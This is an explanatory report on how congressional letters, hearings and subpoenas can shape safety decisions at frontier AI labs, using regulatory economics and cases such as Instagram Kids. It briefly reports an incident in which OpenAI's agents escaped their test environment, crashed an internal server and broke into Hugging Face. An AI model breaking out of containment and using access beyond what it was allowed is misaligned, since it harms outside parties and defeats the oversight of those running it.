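# How legislative inquiries affect internal safety decisions at frontier AI labs

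## What can legislators demand of an AI lab, and who inside the lab decides on safety?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the United States, these companies make most decisions about the safety of their models themselves, under rules they largely wrote, and members of Congress question them about those decisions. A legislative inquiry is any request by legislators for information or testimony, whether through a letter, briefing, interview, hearing, investigation or subpoena (a legally enforceable order to produce documents or testify). The legal force of these forms ranges from letters, which a company can ignore, to subpoenas, which an executive can be jailed for defying.

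A letter sent to OpenAI in August 2026 is an example of the weak kind of demand, which a lab has no legal duty to answer. The month before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for AI developers. Twenty-nine members of the House, led by the Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked for answers by 24 August, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. They asked at what point the company could have halted the incident, and how often in the past year a model in internal use had taken unauthorised action. A lab may still reply to such a letter, as OpenAI did when a group of senators wrote to it in 2024, but it chooses how much to disclose.

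### From a letter to a subpoena

Congress can investigate a company in several ways. The table lists the usual ones from least to most forceful, based on the *Congressional Oversight Manual* from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

| Form | Who can use it | What the company must do | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member letter | Any legislator, of either party | Nothing | Bad publicity at most |
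| Committee request | A committee or subcommittee, usually through its chair | Nothing yet | The committee may turn to a subpoena |
| Briefing | Mostly committees; single members can ask too | Nothing | The same, if a committee asked |
| Transcribed interview | Committee staff, with the witness's consent | Nothing | The committee may order a sworn deposition, if it has that power |
| Hearing | A committee, when its chair decides | An invited witness may decline | A subpoena to appear |
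| Subpoena | A committee; in most House committees, the chair alone | Comply, unless a valid privilege applies | Contempt proceedings or a civil suit |
| Contempt | The full House or Senate, then federal prosecutors | Answer the charge in court | A fine and up to twelve months in jail |

A letter from an individual member of Congress cannot compel an AI lab to do anything, because the power to investigate does not belong to individual members. The Constitution does not mention this power, but the Supreme Court has derived it from the power to legislate, which each chamber holds as a body. Both chambers have delegated the power to investigate to their committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) explains that individual legislators, including ranking members (the senior minority-party members of committees), cannot open an official investigation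 or issue a subpoena. The Justice Department takes the same view of requests that these members send to federal agencies, which may answer at their discretion. A private company presumably has no greater duty to respond.

Members of Congress writing on their own can still publish what they learn or ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to investigate. Under one statute, an executive agency "shall" provide information requested by seven members of the House oversight committee or five members of its Senate counterpart. The statute covers only agencies, so a minority that wanted a lab's test results could at best request whatever the government holds, for instance at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. It is unsettled whether a court would enforce even that request.

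A committee request looks much like a member letter. On 31 July 2026 Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing on the Hugging Face incident, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The two-page letter has no numbered questions and no deadline, which makes it milder than what Casar and Matsui sent, and OpenAI was no more obliged to comply. But Ogles and Ramirez were acting for a committee, which can issue a subpoena if the company stalls. In August The Next Web described theirs as the only formal request about that summer's AI security incidents that had a committee's backing.

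In a briefing, company staff talk to legislators or their aides, usually in private, and the company has a large say in whom it sends. The Congressional Research Service calls such informal contacts, together with voluntary answers to document requests, the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. In a transcribed interview, which is more formal, committee staff question one person in private and keep a verbatim record, normally without an oath.

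If the person will not come, some committees can order a sworn deposition. In the Congress that ends in January 2027, every standing House committee except Rules has this power, but only some Senate committees do, including Commerce and Homeland Security. Under the procedures the House has used, committee lawyers may ask the questions with no member present, the majority and minority get equal time, and the witness may bring a private lawyer. This may well be the most productive form of questioning for a subject as technical as an AI test gone wrong, because staff can quickly obtain testimony from the engineer who knows the facts, and a witness may speak more candidly than in front of cameras.

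Hearings add publicity. Only a committee can hold an official one, but it needs just two members present to take testimony in the House and one in the Senate. An executive who testifies has few of a defendant's rights. He or she has no right to make an opening statement, cross-examine anyone or call other witnesses, and in the House a lawyer may advise only on constitutional rights, chiefly the right against self-incrimination. Minority members can question each witness for five minutes in House committees, and they have a limited right to call witnesses of their own. But they cannot call a hearing themselves, so Casar and his colleagues also wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, to ask for hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

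All standing committees can issue subpoenas. In most House committees, the chair can issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can do so without the ranking member's consent. Since chairs come from the majority party, a House majority can subpoena a lab over the minority's objections. The minority can write to a lab but cannot subpoena it. Which party controls each chamber from January 2027 will therefore determine who holds subpoena power.

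A subpoena can be very broad. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a demand for all of an organisation's records, correspondence and memoranda on a stated subject. Confidentiality is a poor ground for refusal, since federal courts have held that private parties may not withhold documents from Congress merely because a law restricts their release to the public. Congress also maintains that committees can choose whether to honour attorney-client privilege, though a remark by the Supreme Court in 2020 may suggest otherwise. A lab therefore cannot be sure that having its lawyers run an incident investigation will keep the findings from a committee.

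A company normally can't ask a court to strike down a congressional subpoena in advance. It has to refuse, wait for Congress to act, and raise its objections as a defence. Courts have been more willing to hear an early challenge when a committee demands the company's records from a third party. That could matter to AI labs because they contract out some of their testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used an outside firm, Irregular, for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model). If a committee demanded a lab's records from such a firm, the lab might be able to sue before the firm handed them over.

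When a witness persists in refusing, Congress has two practical routes, one of which is criminal. The U.S. Code's *Refusal of witness to testify or produce papers* (2024), section 192 of title 2, makes it a misdemeanour for a summoned witness to default wilfully or to refuse to answer a pertinent question. The statute's text sets a penalty of a $100 to $1,000 fine and one to twelve months in jail. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, so an executive would presumably worry more about the jail term, which an individual would have to serve.

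To seek a conviction, the committee reports the refusal, the full chamber approves the citation, and its presiding officer certifies the facts to a U.S. attorney. A statute requires that attorney to put the case before a grand jury, but the executive branch has repeatedly claimed discretion not to. A conviction does not necessarily get Congress the documents, so a civil suit is better for obtaining them. A court can order compliance, and continued defiance then becomes contempt of court. A federal statute expressly allows the Senate to bring such suits, while the House has relied on court rulings whose scope is open to dispute. Each chamber also has an inherent power to arrest and detain a witness who refuses to comply, but neither seems to have used it since the 1930s.

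A company that refuses a demand can also win the contempt vote on the House floor. Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, refused on First Amendment grounds to hand over unused footage from the documentary *The Selling of the Pentagon*. A House subcommittee voted unanimously to cite him for contempt, and the full committee agreed by 25 to 13. The House then sent the contempt report back to the committee instead of adopting it.

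### Legal limits and the price of lying

Congress may investigate only in aid of legislating. The leading case is *McGrain v. Daugherty*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1927. A Senate committee was investigating the Justice Department's conduct around the Teapot Dome scandal and wanted testimony from the attorney general's brother, a private citizen. He defied the committee, and the Senate's deputy sergeant at arms arrested him. A lower court sided with him because it found that the Senate was really putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that Congress could legislate on the subject and that the testimony would help it do so, and it presumed that the Senate wanted the testimony for that purpose.

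*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limits Congress's power to investigate. The Supreme Court overturned a contempt conviction on due process grounds and warned that Congress has no general authority to expose people's private affairs without a justification in its own functions. If a witness objects to a question, the committee must be able to explain how it bears on the subject under inquiry. The committee must also stay within the jurisdiction its chamber gave it, and it may not act as a prosecutor or a court.

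Neither case gives an AI lab much protection. In late July 2026, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems shut down. A question about how an agent escaped a test is clearly relevant to such legislation. The committee would not need to cite a bill, because it does not have to declare its purpose in advance and courts do not inquire into members' motives. A lab would have a stronger objection to questions about an employee's private life, or to a subpoena whose only evident aim was to establish guilt.

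Lying to a committee carries heavier penalties than refusing it, and those penalties apply well before any subpoena. False testimony under oath is perjury. Most statements to committees are unsworn, and these are covered mainly by section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, uses a document they know to contain one, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme faces up to five years in prison.

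Section 1001 applies more narrowly to legislative matters. It covers administrative business, such as claims for payment and documents that the law requires people to submit. Beyond that, it covers only investigations and reviews conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or "office of the Congress", consistent with the chamber's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Lying to Congress* recounts that the Supreme Court had read the older text, which referred to any "department or agency", to exclude the courts and, by implication, Congress. Congress adopted the current wording in 1996 to bring legislative matters back under the statute.

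A deliberate falsehood in a briefing for the Ogles subcommittee could be a felony, but the same falsehood in a reply to the letter from Casar, Matsui and their 27 co-signatories probably could not, at least under this section, even though that letter asks sharper questions. Chamber rules give members acting alone no authority to open an official investigation, though the phrase "office of the Congress" leaves some room for argument.

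*Obstruction of proceedings before departments, agencies, and committees* (18 U.S.C. § 1505) provides for up to five years in prison for anyone who corruptly, or by threats or force, obstructs an inquiry by either chamber of Congress or one of its committees. Acting corruptly means acting with an improper purpose, and it includes withholding, altering or destroying documents. If a lab deleted its agents' logs to keep them from a committee investigating an incident, the people responsible would risk prosecution. Here too, a committee can only recommend prosecution, and the executive branch decides whether to bring it.

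### Who decides inside the labs

Legislators usually write to the chief executive, but authority over safety is more spread out. At OpenAI, it involves two legal entities. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. The Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the committee in September 2026.

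OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board body in 2024, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel that could halt a release it found unsafe. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 on certain conditions, also support the committee's position. One condition was that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

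Outsiders can't easily tell how hard the committee presses OpenAI. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for information had delayed one on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring as it was done, reports this testimony and also finds no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff. OpenAI could settle the staffing question by disclosing how many people work for the committee.

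Below OpenAI's board, the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. They follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework (a lab's own written rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger). In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of the first because it leaves out the advisory group's role and applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally. Legislators who ask whether OpenAI followed "its framework" should specify which one, because the penalties under SB 53 apply to the narrower second document.

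In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the week after OpenAI dismissed them as safety researchers. They addressed their protest to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. An executive, the responsible scaling officer, is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and this officer together decided whether a model could go ahead, and they were to share their decision with the board and the Trust before proceeding. Google DeepMind is part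 of Google and has relied on internal review. As the company described it in 2025, a Responsibility and Safety Council examines projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg recommends safety measures for more advanced systems. Neither council has the independence from management that a nonprofit's board committee can at least claim.

Many of the decisions that legislators later ask about never reach such bodies, as far as the public can tell. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the weeks before the Hugging Face incident, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious agent activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack came soon after. It is not public whether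 the Safety and Security Committee knew any of this at the time. OpenAI employees seem to have made these important safety decisions in the course of ordinary work.

All these people deal with Congress through the lab's legal and government-affairs staff. Government-affairs staff talk to members' offices and negotiate what a briefing will cover, and lawyers check anything sent in writing. The lawyers have a reason to keep answers short, because a false statement to a committee can be a crime, while an incomplete answer to a voluntary request usually is not. Neither group normally judges whether a model is safe, but collecting the facts for a reply may bring a problem that engineers had treated as routine to an executive's attention for the first time.

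### What counts as a safety decision

A safety decision is a lab's choice that affects how much danger its models pose or how soon anyone finds out about it. Legislators ask about six kinds, which differ considerably in how much a company gives up by reversing them.

- Contracts and reporting channels. A lab decides whether departing staff must sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company, and where a worker can take a concern. Lawyers can redraft such terms quickly and cheaply.
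- Resources, meaning the people, money and computing power that go to safety work. Here every gain for safety research comes out of some other team's budget.
- Disclosure of test results and incidents. Casar, Matsui and their co-signatories complained that OpenAI had published an account of the Hugging Face incident without the relevant logs.
- Product rules, such as what a chatbot may discuss with a teenager.
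- Testing and training: how strictly the lab isolates a model under test, who watches it, and when somebody stops the run. A halt costs the lab time against its competitors.
- Release, which covers whether a model goes out, when, and to whom. This is where the Safety and Security Committee's power to delay is clearest, and where a delay holds back revenue from a finished product.

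## By what routes can an inquiry change a company's decision, and what do other industries show?

Congress can force a lab to hand over documents, but it needs a statute to make the lab rewrite a contract, lengthen a test or hold back a model. Without a statute, the lab's managers make those decisions, so an inquiry can affect them only by changing what the managers know, what they expect to happen next, or whose advice they take.

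### Who raises the alarm

Most inquiries begin with a complaint or a scandal. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that this is a sensible way for legislators to work. They distinguished two ways Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrols", Congress itself inspects samples of an agency's work for violations. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency and complain, and then it responds to the complaints. Patrols use up legislators' time on conduct that bothers nobody. Fire alarms leave most of the monitoring to other people, and a legislator who responds to one earns the gratitude of whoever raised it. Congress may therefore be overseeing agencies a good deal even if it rarely patrols, although many scholars thought it had stopped supervising them.

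This applies only partly to AI labs. Congress can require an agency to publish drafts and take comments, which helps outsiders spot problems. Frontier labs have far fewer such duties, so the people who notice problems are mainly employees, outside testers, journalists and the victims of an incident. A lab has some power over its employees and testers through their contracts, and a non-disparagement agreement can keep them from speaking up. An inquiry into employment terms may therefore matter more than it seems to, because those terms affect whether legislators hear about other problems at all.

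Legislators also have to judge whether an alarm is true. The experts they oversee usually know more than they do and may mislead them, a problem Lupia and McCubbins (1994) examined in *Learning from Oversight*. The gap in knowledge is large with AI. A dismissed researcher and a rival company may both have reasons to exaggerate, and a committee with few technical staff will struggle to tell whether they are doing so.

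In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein concluded that congressional oversight has a significant effect on agencies' behaviour. The effect on labs is probably weaker, because they don't get their budgets and legal powers from Congress as agencies do.

### From a question to a decision

The most mundane route is the work of preparing a reply. Suppose another lab receives the question that Casar and Matsui asked OpenAI about unauthorised action by models in internal use. The government-affairs staff don't know the answer, so they ask the lawyers, who ask the engineers, who may find that several teams have recorded such events in different ways or not at all. If so, the executive who has to sign off on a number learns that the company was not counting properly. The company may then find it easier to fix the gap before replying than to describe it to Congress.

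This works only if the question is specific, which matters more than the legal force of the request. If legislators ask whether a lab takes safety seriously, its staff can answer from the lab's website without learning anything.

A written answer can also constrain the company's later decisions. Suppose a lab tells a senator that outside testers get at least a month with every new model. Once the senator publishes the reply, testers can compare it with their own experience. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies whose claims mislead consumers, so a manager who wants to cut the month to a week now has to convince the company's lawyers. The wording again matters a lot, because testers can show that they got less than a month but not that a lab failed to test "thoroughly". A promise on a product page is probably easier to enforce than one in a letter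 to a senator, because it is debatable whether such a letter misleads consumers.

Publicity puts pressure on a lab through people who can take their work or money elsewhere. The most important may be its researchers, who are scarce and can find jobs at a competitor. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will conclude that they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He advocates more such pressure and supports his argument with examples rather than measurements. A hearing can add to this pressure, but the pressure can also arise without an inquiry. In one of Wiblin's examples, Anthropic said after fierce criticism online that it would rewrite part of a draft federal AI bill it had been circulating privately.

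Some evidence on how investors respond comes from the chemical industry. A 1986 law made American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the government first published the figures in June 1989. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) cites research which found that the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. The companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their industry peers. An inquiry that reveals damaging facts about a lab could work the same way, though investors might not mind a safety problem unless they expect it to cost money.

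An inquiry may also help employees who already wanted a change. Suppose a lab's safety team asked for two more weeks of testing and lost the argument to the product team. If a committee then asks how long the lab tested the model, the safety team can go back to the executive who made the decision and argue that the company will have to defend the shorter period in public. The team now has a stronger case, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model. An inquiry can't help in this way if nobody inside the lab wanted the change, or if the people who did have already left.

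A committee's findings can also prompt other investigations. Congress cannot fine a company, but a regulator or an attorney general may be able to, and plaintiffs' lawyers can use hearing transcripts. The company may then change its conduct to limit its exposure in court, months after the committee has moved on. That delay makes the effect of an inquiry easy to miss, but it is also easy to exaggerate, since the other investigators might have acted anyway.

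Finally, an inquiry can signal that a law is coming. Legislators use hearings to collect evidence for bills, and a company that acts early may persuade them that a bill is unnecessary. Economists have a fairly detailed theory of this route, and it gives reason to be suspicious of the voluntary measures companies offer.

### The cheapest way to head off a law

The final version of Maxwell and colleagues' model, published in 2000, has three stages. In the first, companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. In the second, consumers see these cuts and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. In the third, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

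Consumers must inform themselves, find each other and agree on a strategy before they can lobby for a law. Because this takes effort, they will settle for somewhat less than the law would have given them. Companies can take advantage of this by cutting pollution just enough that a campaign is not worth the trouble.

How much the companies do voluntarily depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If it is very hard, nobody campaigns and the companies do nothing. As it gets easier, they must do more to prevent a campaign. In some versions of the model, once organising is easy enough, preventing a campaign costs more than fighting it, and the companies stop acting voluntarily. An inquiry presumably makes organising easier, because it publishes facts that campaigners would otherwise have to find themselves.

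To test the idea, Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time and whose total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They compared American states over those years, using membership of two conservation groups per resident as a measure of the threat of regulation. Because pollution might itself affect who joins such groups, they used the membership predicted from a state's education levels, voting and similar traits. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. That fits the model, but membership is a rough measure of the threat of a law, and companies in those states may also have had customers and workers who disliked pollution.

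The model rests on two assumptions that are doubtful for AI labs. The first is that the public can see what companies have done voluntarily, but outsiders can rarely see how a lab tests its AI systems. The second is that a voluntary step is binding, for instance because a company has built it into its plant, but a lab can quickly withdraw a published policy.

In an invented example, a proposed law would cost a firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, so the firm's expected cost is 30 if it does nothing. A real safety measure costs 10 and halves the chance of the law passing to 15%, for a total expected cost of 25. Announcing a measure without carrying it out costs 1 and cuts the chance to 20%, because some legislators believe it. The firm chooses the announcement because its total expected cost is only 21.

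Now suppose legislators ask for test records and see that little has changed. The announcement then lowers the chance of the law only to 28%.

| The firm's choice | Cost of the choice | Chance of the law, no checking | Expected total | Chance of the law, with checking | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 30% | 30 | 30% | 30 |
| Announce a measure | 1 | 20% | 21 | 28% | 29 |
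| Take the measure | 10 | 15% | 25 | 15% | 25 |

The real measure is now the cheapest choice, although neither the law nor the measure has changed. With these numbers, a mere announcement is still cheaper unless checking keeps the chance of the law passing after one above 24%.

Checking a firm's records does not help much if the law is unlikely to pass. If the initial chance is 10% instead of 30%, the firm's expected cost is 10 if it does nothing and 15 if it adopts a real measure that halves the chance. It will do nothing, however carefully legislators examine its records. To change the firm's decision, an inquiry therefore needs both a credible threat of legislation and some ability to verify what the firm does, and a lab can weaken the threat by lobbying against the bill.

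The example leaves out one reason to take real measures, which is that voluntary cuts in the model count towards whatever the law later requires. A company that acts early therefore has less left to do. Similarly, a lab that builds a proper incident-reporting system today would save money if Congress made one compulsory next year.

Competition weakens a lab's incentive to restrain itself, because if its restraint persuades Congress to drop a bill, its rivals benefit without restraining themselves. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies acting separately can still prevent a law, but in fewer circumstances than when they coordinate, since each would prefer that the others make the effort. A letter about one lab's conduct may partly overcome this problem, because it gives that lab a reason of its own to act, which a general threat to the industry does not.

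Maxwell and colleagues conclude that, if their assumptions hold, companies and consumers both gain when voluntary action replaces a law. Companies would offer it only if they benefited, and consumers would accept it only if it left them better off than a costly campaign for the law. But if nobody can check whether a company has done what it announced, consumers may give up the campaign and get nothing.

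### Do companies keep such promises?

The chemical industry's public standing collapsed in the 1980s, especially after the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Each company chose its own goals, assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

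King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that the law required factories to report. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from each facility, given its size and line of business, and measured whether it polluted more or less than that.

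Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After the programme started, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The difference was statistically significant in King and Lenox's basic analysis but disappeared when they allowed for fixed differences between firms. The second analysis can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that Responsible Care made its members worse, but they were more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

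The industry improved faster after 1990 because non-members did, while members continued at roughly their old pace. Lenox later gave public pressure and more efficient production as the main reasons for the industry's progress, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, the industry replied that it had since replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, reports more encouraging results from later research, in which members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also describes evidence that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears.

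Responsible Care resembles the labs' safety frameworks, in which each company also sets its own thresholds and largely judges its own compliance. A framework may reassure legislators whether or not it changes any tests. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so a weak performer can't hide as easily as one chemical firm among 160 could. The bigger difference is that King and Lenox could test the programme because a law already required every factory to report the same outcomes. Nobody has a comparable measure of how safely the labs behave, so researchers could not repeat the study on them.

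Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 went on to comply better after committing to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

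The finding on threats complicates the pre-emption model, in which threats produce voluntary action. One explanation is that threats produce promises and surveillance gets companies to keep them. Another is that facilities that volunteer without a threat may have meant to improve all along. Short and Toffel studied facilities that chose whether to commit, so the two explanations are hard to separate. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

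This suggests that a single hearing will have little effect on an AI lab. A Clean Air Act inspector can return the next year with legal powers. A congressional committee may have moved on to another subject, and it can't inspect a lab's test environment the way a regulator inspects a smokestack. Repeated questions about the same commitment would come closer to what Short and Toffel found effective. The result on poor compliers also gives legislators a reason to check a lab's record before accepting a new promise.

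### What companies report while someone is looking

An investigation can also change what a company says about itself without changing how it operates. Accounting research offers the clearest measurements. *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) studied 23 American firms in five industries that stood to gain protection from foreign competition if the US International Trade Commission found that imports were hurting them, so their managers had a reason to make profits look low.

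Profit differs from cash flow because of accruals, which are accounting entries such as an allowance for customers who may not pay. Managers have some freedom in setting them. Jones estimated each firm's normal accruals from its change in revenue and its stock of property, plant and equipment:

Discretionary accruals = total accruals − (a + b₁ × change in revenue + b₂ × property, plant and equipment)

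Every term is divided by the firm's assets, and a, b₁ and b₂ come from the firm's other years. Jones attributed any accruals the formula could not explain to the managers' discretion. These discretionary accruals lowered reported income most in the year the commission completed its investigation.

The firms Jones studied wanted the investigation to succeed, but a lab under inquiry normally wants the inquiry to end. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* is a closer parallel because it covers companies that were the targets of investigations. A company suspected of abusing its market power has good reason to look less profitable. The targets' discretionary accruals were lower during the investigation, while those of a matched group of uninvestigated companies stayed the same.

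Companies are less willing to adjust what they show an inquiry when another audience will see it too. In *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, Godsell, Welker and Zhang found that firms lowered their reported earnings less if they were raising money, presumably because investors would see the same accounts. *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, Smith School of Business' plain-language account of that research, adds that private firms lowered their earnings more than public ones, which have a share price to protect.

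Labs are unlikely to respond to Congress by adjusting their accruals, but they could adjust figures that they define themselves, such as the number of "serious" incidents in a year. A lab under scrutiny could narrow the definition and report fewer incidents without changing how its models behave. Its investors may not restrain it here, since they would also prefer to hear of fewer incidents. The studies don't directly estimate how often labs would do this, because they concern trade and antitrust authorities, and profit is far easier to measure than safety. But they do suggest that legislators should ask for the definition and the underlying records along with the total.

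### Instagram Kids, 2021

One decision at Facebook, now called Meta, involved several of these routes. In March 2021, BuzzFeed News reported that the company was building a version of Instagram for children under 13. In April, Democratic legislators, including Senator Ed Markey, wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with questions about the plan. In May, 44 attorneys general asked him to abandon it, but Facebook continued the work.

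On 14 September the Wall Street Journal published internal research that a Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, had copied, including findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Markey and two House members wrote again the next day and urged Facebook to drop the children's version. A Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing for 30 September to question the company's head of safety, Antigone Davis. On 27 September, three days before the hearing, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, announced that he was pausing Instagram Kids. He said he still believed in the project and wanted time to talk to parents, experts and policymakers.

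The hearing gave Facebook an obvious reason to act that week, since Davis would otherwise have had to defend an unpopular product under hostile questioning. But the company had withstood the legislators' letter and the attorneys general for months, until the leak in September. The leak led to the hearing, and it also alarmed parents, advertisers and Facebook's own staff. Mosseri would quite possibly have paused the project even without a hearing, though perhaps not on that Monday.

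Later events make the inquiry look somewhat more important. Haugen testified on 5 October, and in November a group of attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. Mosseri appeared before the subcommittee in December and would not promise to cancel the project permanently. By 2024 Meta had still not released it, although legislators could not enforce the pause.

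The Instagram Kids case is useful evidence about AI labs' product rules, but weaker evidence about their training and testing. The app was a consumer product that anyone could understand, and it involved children, which united both parties. It is much harder to stir public outrage over how a lab isolates a model during a test. Pausing an unreleased app also cost Facebook little immediate revenue, whereas a lab that pauses a training run must leave very expensive computers idle or find other uses for them.

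### Five checks on cause and effect

A company can have several reasons for the same decision. Innes and Sam (2008) list motives for voluntary pollution cuts that include fending off stricter standards, provoking stricter ones that hurt rivals more, avoiding lawsuits or boycotts, and getting fewer inspections. An observer can see the cut but not the motives behind it. The same is true when a lab changes a policy after a letter from Congress, so it helps to ask five questions about every case. The examples in the table are invented.

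| Check | Question | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the company decide after the inquiry began, or after it learned that one was coming? | A lab drops a contract term nine days after senators ask about it, and its records show no earlier plan | The lab had told staff about the change a month before the letter |
| Specificity | Does the change match what legislators asked about? | They ask how agents reached the internet during a test, and the lab cuts internet access for such tests | The lab responds with grants for university research |
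| Cost | Did the company give up something it valued? | It delays a finished model by six weeks | It publishes a page that restates its existing policy |
| Persistence | Did the change last after attention moved elsewhere? | The new test rules still apply two years later | The lab relaxes them a month after the hearing |
| Rival causes | Can the inquiry explain the change better than other pressures can? | Two labs face the same press coverage, and only the one that received a letter changes its rules | A court orders the same change in the same week |

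A case usually fails if the company made its decision before the letter arrived, because the letter cannot have caused it. The exception is a company that hears of an inquiry early and acts before the formal request arrives, as Facebook may have done. The other checks are matters of degree. A change that takes a lab little effort can still be real and useful. For example, deleting a harmful contract term may free hundreds of people to speak. But the lab might have made such a change for little reason.

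The hardest part of attributing a company's decision to an inquiry is ruling out other causes, because the event that alarms Congress also alarms others. The best evidence would be dated internal documents or testimony from people who took part in the decision. Without either, a comparison with a similar lab that received no letter from Congress can help. If several causes remain plausible, we can fairly conclude only that the inquiry may have contributed, for instance by making the decision come sooner.

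The Instagram Kids case passes on timing and specificity, because Facebook paused the product legislators had objected to, after their letters and days before a scheduled hearing. The pause was moderately costly and lasted for years. The case fails on rival causes, because the leaked research and the attorneys general could explain the pause without the Senate. If the hearing had an effect, it was most likely on the date of the pause.

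## What did the 2024 letters to OpenAI change?

In the summer of 2024, eight members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters. They asked about its safety testing, its promise of computing power for safety research, and contracts that stopped former employees from criticising it. OpenAI answered the first letter within nine days, and in September a Senate subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside the labs. Enough time has passed to see which of OpenAI's promises lasted. Crediting the legislators with those promises is harder, because OpenAI had begun to back down on the contracts two months before the first letter arrived.

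### What OpenAI had already conceded

In mid-May 2024, the news site Vox reported on the agreements that people had to sign when they left OpenAI. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, employees who refused to sign would forfeit their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Those who signed could lose it later if they criticised OpenAI in public, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman wrote on X that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was already fixing its exit paperwork.

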